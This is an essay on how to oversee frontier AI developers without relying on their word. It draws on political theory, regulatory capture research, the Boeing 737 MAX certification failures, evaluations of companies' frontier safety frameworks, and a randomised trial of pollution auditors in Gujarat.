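# Designing oversight of AI developers without trusting them

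## What it means to design oversight without trust

Oversight of AI developers means checking whether the companies that build AI systems do so safely and within the law, and making them change course when they do not. The companies that matter most are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models are among the most capable available. Government inspectors, audit firms, courts, journalists, and employees who report what they have seen all do some of the checking. All of these are watchers, whose task is to check a company or an agency from a position it ought not to control.

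A developer knows far more about its models than any outsider. It chose the training data, ran the safety tests (including any it later dropped or repeated), and can use a model internally before anyone else knows it exists. It also gains from favourable findings, because a model that looks safe reaches customers sooner and attracts fewer rules. Careful and careless companies therefore have reason to publish much the same reassuring report, so outsiders can't easily tell from the report alone which companies are careful.

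Designing oversight without trust means that no assurance to the public should depend on a developer's unverified word. This principle can apply to a company whose staff are all conscientious, just as a shop counts the till at closing time without accusing the cashier of theft. People often confuse it with the claim that developers are greedy, reckless or deceitful, which needs evidence about particular people. Defenders of AI companies often respond to the principle by pointing to the sincerity of the safety staff, and critics sometimes suppose that they must prove bad faith before they can ask for an inspection. The slogan "trust but verify" does not settle the matter, because it leaves open what should happen where nobody can verify.

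### Supposing every man a knave

The idea of designing oversight without trust is much older than computing. In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, David Hume adopted a maxim from earlier political writers that anyone designing a constitution's checks should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest. The checks should then make that interest serve the public. Otherwise, Hume argued, citizens can rely only on the good will of their rulers, which he considered no security at all.

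Hume found it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics" and "false in fact", and he explained this by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains people much less when they act together than when they act alone, because a man who does something shabby for his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore his opponents' complaints. Voting makes this worse, because an assembly whose majority is swayed by self-interest acts as though it had no public-spirited members. The reasoning applies fairly directly to companies. A developer may employ hundreds of people who would accept a delay for the sake of safety and still release on schedule, because a few executives or a majority of the board make the decision.

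Hume's main example is less comfortable for a modern designer of oversight. The House of Commons controlled the money and so could have taken over every other power in the British state. Hume thought it held back because the Crown could offer its members offices, which gave them a reason to restrain the House. He knew that critics called this corruption, and he drew the line at private bribery, but he thought some dependence of this kind was inseparable from a mixed constitution. So Hume, who wrote the best-known statement of institutional distrust, also defended an arrangement in which one power used jobs to keep the favor of the people watching it. Someone who accepts his maxim still has to decide which kinds of dependence to tolerate.

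James Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, was stricter about dependence and wanted the members of each branch of government to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and to depend on them as little as possible for their pay. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, though the internal evidence favours Madison.) Without independence over pay, he wrote, their independence in everything else "would be merely nominal". He made an exception for appointing judges, because the method of selection should aim at the special qualifications the job needs, and because a judge who holds office permanently soon stops feeling dependent on whoever made the appointment. An overseer's independence may therefore depend more on the rules for dismissal than on the rules for selection.

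Besides independence, Madison's scheme gives office-holders the legal means to resist encroachment and a personal motive to use them. This is what he meant by saying that ambition must counteract ambition. An inspector who is fully independent but gains nothing from finding problems may find few. Madison also doubted the value of a single drastic power. He thought an absolute veto might go unused on ordinary occasions for lack of firmness and be abused on extraordinary ones. A regulator that can only shut a developer down has the same problem, because most findings will seem too small to justify a shutdown.

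In *A republican dispersion of powers*, Philip Pettit (2020) gives a reason for distrust that doesn't depend on bad motives. In the republican tradition, people are free only if they have no master, and even a wholly good-willed master is still a master. Pettit applies this idea mainly to the state. If it is extended to companies, it implies that a public whose safety depends on a developer's continued good behaviour is at that developer's mercy even while the developer behaves well.

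The republican remedy is to disperse power. A constitution can separate functions, make several bodies share one function, or hand a task to an outside agency such as an inspectorate or a commission of inquiry. Pettit concedes that the government or legislature will usually appoint such an agency itself. How independent the agency is depends on how far the appointing power can resist its judgments, formally or in practice. He adds that no such constitution lasts unless citizens challenge those in power, whether in the courts, the media or the streets. The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon, in *Counter-Democracy* (2006), treated this vigilance as a form of democratic power that citizens exercise between elections by watching officials, denouncing them and rating their performance. He also warned that permanent suspicion can turn into a rejection of politics altogether.

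John Braithwaite's (1998) chapter in *Trust and Governance*, a collection edited by Valerie Braithwaite and Margaret Levi, begins from the damage that distrust does to personal relations and workplaces. Trust is valuable, but more trust also creates more chances for someone to breach it. He proposed building distrust deep into institutions so that people could safely trust one another in daily life. A jury, for example, has twelve citizens decide instead of one, in case one of them is corrupt, and no juror needs to take offence.

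The sociologist Piotr Sztompka (1997), in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, made a similar argument about whole societies. Democracy produces a culture of trust by institutionalising distrust at many levels. A second paradox is that the effect is strongest when distrust stays in the background as insurance, which people use sparingly and only after significant breaches. This is hard to apply to oversight of companies, because routine inspection does not wait for a breach. One possible solution is to make inspections frequent and dull but penalties rare. That is an inference from Sztompka's argument, however, and he does not measure how often people can act on distrust before it stops producing trust.

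### From principles to a campaign

Legal scholarship on the European Union's AI Act has reduced a dozen such democratic devices to six principles. These principles originally concerned the people who oversee particular AI systems, such as a doctor who decides whether to follow a diagnostic program or an auditor who later reviews the program's record. They apply primarily to public bodies. The right-hand column below extends them to the companies that build the models.

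| Principle | For the human overseers of an AI system | Extended to a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Whoever installs an overseer gives reasons and evidence that the overseer can do the job | The company and its watchers produce evidence that their safety checks catch what they should |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so that none depends on repeat business | Outside evaluators serve fixed terms |
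| Collective decisions | Several people decide, so that one bad motive does not settle the outcome | A panel signs off on a safety claim |
| Limited competence of institutions | Each body has bounded powers, and others can check it | No single body sets the standard, does the audit and hears the appeal |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can complain, appeal or sue when oversight fails | Outsiders can challenge a company's safety decisions |
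| Transparency | The public can see whether oversight is real and how well it works | Companies and watchers publish methods and results |

The principles can conflict with one another. Rotation protects auditors from capture but removes them just as they have learned the job. Groups can correct individual errors or amplify them, and pooling the judgments of only two people almost never improves them. Extending the principles to AI developers also leaves gaps. A hospital doctor has no particular reason to hide the program's mistakes from the hospital, but a developer may have strong reasons to hide its model's mistakes from everyone. None of the six principles directly addresses concealed evidence, and they cover money only as it affects an auditor who hopes for another contract.

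Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) makes a blunter version of the design claim. Its name comes from computer security, where "zero trust" means checking every request, including those from inside the network. The three are American advocacy groups, and the document is a campaign position that ends with an appeal to join the fight against Big Tech. Its three principles are to enforce existing laws immediately, prefer simple bright-line rules, and make companies prove at each stage that their systems are not harmful. The third is modeled on drug approval, in which a manufacturer must satisfy the regulator before selling a drug, and about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials are approved. The groups do not demand an equivalent agency for AI.

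The framework contains both claims from the start of this section. Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC criticise the companies' conduct, describing a "toxic arms race" among "surveillance giants". A reader can reject that charge and still accept the rule on the burden of proof, because the rule does not depend on it. Moving the burden does not ensure that the evidence is honest, however. Drug makers run or commission their own trials, and a regulator still needs some way of checking the results they submit. The three groups recognise part of this problem. They are wary of schemes that rely mainly on audits, especially audits by the company itself or by contractors it hires, and they ask for independent third parties with full access to the data. They do not say who would choose and pay those third parties.

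### How a watcher comes to serve the watched

An overseer that starts out independent can be captured, meaning that its work steadily shifts away from the public's interests and towards those of the people or organisations it watches. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture more narrowly for government regulation: an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A convincing diagnosis needs three things: an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

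Carpenter and Moss set the bar this high because observers allege capture too readily. For example, scholars have long cited a letter of 1892 as proof that the new Interstate Commerce Commission was captured. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who was soon to become US attorney general, wrote it to a railroad president who wanted to abolish the commission. Olney advised keeping it, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected this to happen.

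Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the arrangement or replacing it entirely. The agencies their contributors examined were mostly not completely captured, which is a reason to try repairing agencies before abolishing them. The older theory, made famous by the economist George Stigler, described firms using regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think recent cases more often look like "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken the rules or their enforcement. A frontier developer could want either light rules for itself or heavy rules that only a rich company can afford.

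Diagnosing capture requires proof of intent, but a designer can close a route to capture before anyone has used it. Carpenter and Moss describe several routes. One is money, which can take the form of campaign contributions, implicit bribes or, for a private auditor, the fee. Another is the revolving door between regulators and industry. One telecommunications commissioner, who had cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions, left just over a year later for a vice-presidency at a regulated company, though Carpenter and Moss caution that this only makes capture plausible. Industry can also influence oversight through information, because an overseer that learns about the industry mainly from the industry will find it hard to ask questions the industry has not thought of or would rather avoid. Finally, threats of political or legal retaliation can deter a regulator who wants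 to do the right thing.

Shared outlook is the hardest route to detect. James Kwak, writing in the same volume, calls it cultural capture, in which regulators who have had enough contact with firms begin to think like them, often without noticing, and cannot easily imagine another approach. AI seems especially exposed because few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked at AI companies or may want to. Political removal belongs on the list too, although Carpenter and Moss do not name it separately. An industry with friends in government doesn't need to persuade a difficult overseer if those friends can dismiss the overseer or cut the budget.

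### Patrols, alarms and the price of cheating

An independent overseer still needs a way to find out what those it oversees are doing. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways in which the US Congress oversees government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, hoping to catch violations and discourage others. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it acts when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that scholars who accused Congress of neglecting oversight had counted only the police patrols. They argued that legislators sensibly preferred fire alarms, which took less of their time and directed them to the problems voters cared about.

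Alarms, which rely on people to complain, are less useful when the people at risk cannot detect the danger. A customer whom a lender's software wrongly rejects at least knows about the rejection. But nobody outside a developer can complain about a dangerous test result on a model the company has not announced, so only its staff can raise the alarm. Some harms may also happen too suddenly for a complaint to help. Patrols can in principle catch such cases, but an inspector who samples badly or gives notice before each visit will miss them too. The two methods tend to miss different problems, so a system that uses only one is easier to cheat.

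Detection deters nobody unless something follows. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard treatment in 1968. Let G be what a firm gains by cheating, p the probability that it gets caught and punished, and F the penalty. A firm that cares only about its expected profit will comply when

p × F > G.

Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by skipping a safety test and releasing earlier. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion for skipping the test to lose money on average. If the chance is 50%, a little over $400 million is enough.

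The probability p is the product of the chances that someone inspects, that the inspection uncovers the breach, and that an authority acts on it. If these are 50%, 40% and 25%, p is the 5% in the example. Better inspectors can raise the second figure, but this changes p little if the authority rarely acts. Penalties are also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If its total worth is W, a fine can deter it only if p is greater than G divided by W. Fines may not deter a company that expects a very large gain from the release, or expects to fail without it. In that case, only the power to stop the activity beforehand will help.

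The condition describes a knave in Hume's sense, someone who calculates his own interest and feels no shame. Real firms also comply out of habit or conscience, and they sometimes break rules by mistake, which no fine can fully prevent. The condition is still the right test for a design that must not rely on good character.

### Whether distrust drives out cooperation

The main objection to this approach is that people who feel distrusted may behave worse. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld measured this effect in an experiment published in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player, the agent, held 120 points and could give any number of them to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Beforehand, the principal could either impose a minimum or leave the choice free, and the agents stated what they would give in each case. A purely selfish agent would give nothing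 when free and the minimum when controlled, so the principal should gain from imposing a minimum.

On average, imposing a minimum reduced what agents gave. When the principal could require at least 10 points, agents gave about 23 if left free and about 17.5 if the principal imposed the minimum. When the minimum was only 5, the average fell from about 25 to about 12. Falk and Kosfeld attributed the drop to agents feeling that the principal mistrusted them. The weaker control did more damage, which matters for a legislature considering a token audit, because such an audit signals suspicion and secures very little. Pettit and other contributors to Braithwaite and Levi's volume had already argued that feeling trusted can lead officials to behave well.

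The loss could be real for oversight of AI companies. Much of what an inspector needs to know is in engineers' heads, and engineers who resent the inspector can answer each question truthfully without volunteering anything. A company that expects a hostile reading of its documents may also write less down.

Braithwaite replies that institutions can be designed around distrust while the people involved still trust each other. If the law requires inspectors to visit every site of every firm on a schedule, a visit implies no judgment of the engineer who works there, and the inspector and engineer can get on well. German and Austrian companies work somewhat like this, with one board that manages and a separate board that supervises it. Braithwaite's work on regulation takes a similar approach. In his regulatory pyramid, officials start with persuasion and escalate towards penalties only when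 persuasion fails. He has also argued for tripartism, which gives public-interest groups a place alongside the regulator and the firm.

Later experiments give the reply some support. They reproduced Falk and Kosfeld's effect among players who had made informal agreements, but the effect disappeared when the binding minimum applied to both parties. A control seems less insulting when it applies to everyone. The evidence is limited in either direction, since these were games between individuals for small stakes, and if Hume was right about honour, a corporation has less good will to lose than a person does. But the experiments do suggest that oversight should apply to all frontier developers by rule, and that a special regime for one company under suspicion will reduce cooperation more.

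### Watching the state, and six questions

Most of these arrangements give power to a government, and governments have interests of their own. They buy AI systems, want AI companies based in their countries, and may want models for their armies or police. Officials with the power to inspect a company can go easy on a political friend or harass a critic. Madison wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged "to controul itself". Geoffrey Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, treats the question of who guards the guardians as the central one for institutional design, and connects it with Hume's maxim that every man should be counted a knave, which applies to inspectors too.

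Adding a guardian above each guardian only moves the problem up a level. Madison also had little faith in an authority independent of society as a whole, which might side with the oppressor or even turn on everyone. He favored several bodies with different origins and interests, each able to check the others. For AI, this suggests a regulator whose decisions a court can review and whose files a legislature can demand, with employees and journalists able to reveal what it keeps quiet. No body in this arrangement sits above the rest, and its weakness is that one strong interest may capture several of them at once.

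This raises six questions, which apply equally to an aircraft regulator, a nuclear inspectorate or a team of evaluators inside an AI company. An honest answer to each will usually show where an arrangement still depends on taking somebody's word.

1. Who appoints the watcher, and who can dismiss it? The power to dismiss deserves the closer look, since a company or minister who can end a mandate early has influence on every day of it.

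2. Who pays? The source of the money matters, and so does whether the payer can reduce or withhold it after an unwelcome finding.

3. What can the watcher see without permission? If the developer selects the documents, the models and the staff for interview, the watcher is checking the developer's selection.

4. Who can start an inquiry? The answer may be the watcher alone, or it may include employees, rival firms and members of the public. In court the question becomes one of standing, the legal entitlement to bring a particular complaint or lawsuit.

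5. What must follow a finding? The possibilities run from nothing, through a duty to reply in public, to a fine or a halt, and the deterrence condition gives a rough idea of how much is enough.

6. Who checks the watcher? Somebody else has to be able to repeat a sample of its measurements, review its decisions or expose its silence, and that somebody should not owe the watcher a job.

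## Boeing and the practice of letting a manufacturer certify itself

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every aircraft made in the United States before it enters service, but many of the people who do the checking on its behalf work for the manufacturer. The FAA has delegated work this way for more than fifty years, and regulators in other countries also delegate certification. The FAA's practice drew strong criticism after two crashes of a new Boeing model, the 737 MAX, killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

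### How Boeing employees act for the regulator

The FAA delegates because it has too few engineers and because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. A panel of international regulators that reviewed the MAX counted 45 staff in the FAA office overseeing Boeing. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. Boeing had about 1,500 employees authorised to act for the FAA, or roughly 60 for each FAA engineer.

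For a new model, Boeing draws up plans listing the tasks needed to show that the design meets the rules. The FAA decides which tasks to keep and which to hand to Boeing's authorised representatives, who are paid by Boeing but must act in the FAA's interest. These representatives examine the tests and analyses and decide whether the design complies. The FAA then reviews their work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the FAA can delegate signing it too.

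The FAA meant to delegate routine items and keep anything novel or critical to safety. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

The representatives had also become less closely tied to the FAA. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Since 2005, Boeing has appointed and managed the representatives under the current programme, and its managers stand between them and the FAA's specialists. A former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they stopped making the decisions the FAA would make.

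The safety record under delegation was strong. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers did much of the certification work. But in February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned the agency that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company with a large financial stake to always judge its own compliance correctly.

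### MCAS, from design change to approval

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

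Boeing had a financial reason to make the software seem unremarkable. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 and held options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. The House committee found no sign that Boeing ever gave the FAA the simulator result, and no rule required it to.

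In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system, while still using the name MCAS internally. They did so because, according to their minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives approved the plan.

The most important change came on 30 March 2016, when two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. One of them, the chief project engineer, later told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Neither did the office overseeing Boeing, which had delegated the certification of MCAS to the company. FAA test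 pilots knew about the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices.

At least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second result and could have objected. Another representative had asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, and in June 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation. Boeing colleagues explained these concerns away, and nobody passed them to the FAA. Airline pilots might also have objected, but most did not know MCAS existed.

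The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive that did not mention MCAS, and the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and killed 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

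### What the reviews found

Boeing replied to the House committee that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS and had described it as new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software's existence but objected to how Boeing had described it, and other reviewers supported them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not examine it closely. The international panel concluded that a fully informed FAA would probably have asked for a separate technical paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary, however, judged certification effective overall and recommended improvements within the existing arrangement.

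Much of the MCAS story can be explained by an understaffed agency depending on Boeing for its information, which is a simpler explanation than the regulatory capture the House staff blamed. There is better evidence of capture in FAA managers' decisions to side with Boeing over their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, though only a quarter of the staff surveyed across the wider safety organisation replied. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

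Fines were too small to change this. In December 2015 Boeing settled a group of unrelated enforcement cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to pay if it failed to improve. Even if Boeing had been sure to pay the full $36 million, that would not deter a company with $200 million at stake. In January 2021, after the crashes, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. But a penalty that follows only from a crash does not deter people who don't expect one.

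### Withdrawing delegation and giving it back

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve the people Boeing chooses as representatives and to assign its own advisers to them. Companies may not interfere with the representatives' work, and must disclose details of systems that can move critical controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certification of a critical design feature.

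Boeing still pays the representatives. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against them, because managers could still influence their salaries and furloughs.

A different kind of failure occurred on 5 January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 minutes after an Alaska Airlines flight left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and that nobody had put back its four bolts. The FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, according to the Centre for Aviation's *US FAA to allow limited delegation to Boeing for airworthiness certificates* (2025).

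The accident suggests that ending delegation is not enough. In 2019 the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so the agency itself had certified this aircraft. A final inspection could not easily reveal missing bolts behind a cabin wall, and the factory had no record that anyone had opened the door plug. An inspector has to be on the factory floor, or have reliable records from it, to catch such a mistake.

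The FAA (2025) let Boeing resume certifying some MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September 2025, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. After eight months of comparable findings in Boeing's weeks and its own, the FAA (2026) restored Boeing's authority to certify all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

The FAA and Boeing inspected aircraft in alternating weeks, so the FAA could compare their results. That comparison is better evidence than a promise to improve. But Boeing knew whose week it was, and matching results could also mean that both sets of inspectors had missed the same defects. The trial also tested only the final sign-off of each aircraft, which the trade magazine Airways pointed out is separate from approving the design. It therefore did not address design failures such as MCAS. Boeing kept its wider delegation throughout, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed it for three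 years.

### Protecting the pilot who reports

Aviation also relies heavily on people reporting their own mistakes. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early. Another airline's crew had nearly done the same weeks before, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The FAA began collecting reports of such errors, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

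NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

The system's designers gave pilots' names to an agency that could not use them against the pilots, so pilots did not have to trust the FAA. The protection does not cover a manufacturer that hides a defect. The scheme therefore fits Braithwaite's idea of distrusting institutions so that individuals can deal openly with each other. Duties to report AI incidents, by contrast, mostly fall on the company, which has more to lose from a candid account.

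The confidential reporting system serves people who fly, maintain and direct aircraft, and Boeing's representatives had no comparable way to report doubts about a design. The system also doesn't require anyone to act on a report. American pilots filed reports about the MAX in November 2018, including a complaint that the manual was badly inadequate, but the FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

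### Developers that grade themselves

Frontier developers have more freedom than Boeing had. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will look for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. Each company writes its own standard, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results permit a release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant a framework did not mention a practice, and 100% meant it met the highest possible standard. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

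The results on independent oversight were especially poor. Eight companies scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI scored well for having a safety advisory group and a board committee that can reverse decisions, but its leadership can act without the advisory group. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, which would check whether it had followed its procedures but not whether they worked. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

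These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scorers also disclose a conflict of interest, since their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so others can check for favouritism.

A developer can also rewrite its own standard, whereas Boeing could not rewrite the FAA's rules. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. In February 2026, in a later version of its framework than the one they scored, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so vague promises are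 also legally safer.

The comparison with Boeing has several limits. Aviation, unlike AI, has settled technical standards, written by the regulator and informed by decades of accident investigations. The FAA can refuse a certificate or ground a fleet, whereas no American law requires a developer to obtain a certificate before releasing a model. Boeing's representatives at least had a formal duty to the regulator, while a developer's safety staff usually answer only to the company.

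Some of the gaps in the frameworks are excusable because nobody yet knows how to measure certain risks, but that is a poor excuse for lacking auditors and risk officers, which banks and nuclear operators have had for decades. On governance, combining the companies' best commitments would give a score of 75%, against a median of 20%, so most companies scored low because they had not adopted commitments that a competitor had already made.

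### The six questions

| Question | Boeing's representatives when the FAA approved the MAX | Frontier developers under their own frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the watcher? | Boeing appointed them. The FAA could remove them but seldom did, and a removal could take years | The company |
| Who pays? | Boeing | The company |
| What can the watcher see without permission? | Representatives saw a great deal. The FAA depended largely on what Boeing passed on | Staff may see a great deal. Outsiders see what the company chooses to show them |
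| Who can start an inquiry? | The FAA. Representatives had to raise most concerns through Boeing | Mainly the company, though Anthropic and G42 promise staff an anonymous channel |
| What must follow a finding? | The FAA could withhold approval, but a representative's concern did not have to reach it | Whatever the framework promises, often with room for discretion |
| Who checks the watcher? | The inspector general, Congress and foreign regulators, mostly after the crashes | Usually nobody. Anthropic and G42 firmly promise regular outside compliance reviews |

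The 2020 Act improved how Boeing's certifiers are appointed and the access they have, but it did not change how they are paid. Nobody can tell from the MAX case how much pay mattered, because Boeing also appointed and managed the people it paid. Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, in which researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors and then checked the auditors' readings.

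## The Gujarat experiment with auditors whom the audited firm does not choose or pay

Private auditors check company accounts, food safety, timber and carbon offsets, and in almost all of these markets the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Economists had studied this conflict of interest mostly in theory until four of them worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to remove it for some factories and leave it in place for others. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of the two-year trial. The researchers knew of no earlier reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives to tell the truth.

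### An audit system that nobody believed

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

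The court foresaw that auditors might cheat and added safeguards. The board had to recertify each four-person audit team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for no more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose certification, and a plant that filed no report risked closure.

Under these rules, the plant still chose its auditor. It had to find a new one after three years, but it could look for another lenient firm, so a reputation for leniency still brought in work. Auditors and plant managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and plants under the old system reported paying about $480 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost around $800. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often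 skipped some of the measurements and made up the numbers.

The board assumed that the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board ignored the reports. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to put the data "to meaningful use" (Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, 2016).

### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected about half the plants in each region for a new arrangement, which began in 2009, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

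Each selected plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers chose at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised for the study. The fee was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

Engineering colleges then remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These backchecks covered the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Auditors knew how likely a backcheck was, but not which plants the colleges would visit. The colleges were qualified to audit a different, more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.

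In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two. An auditor whose readings matched the backchecks exactly scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

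### More honest reports and less pollution

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The discrepancy was especially large for airborne particles. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

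Across all pollutants, the colleges found about 56% of readings within the limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%. From this gap, the trial estimated that auditors falsely reported compliance for 29% of readings. Under the new arrangement, false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some cheating continued, as auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there.

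In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms volunteering for the new arrangement. The comparison is good evidence that the auditors' terms of work mattered more than their character, as Hume's maxim would suggest.

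Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that helped run the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they gave reasons to think those readings were genuine.

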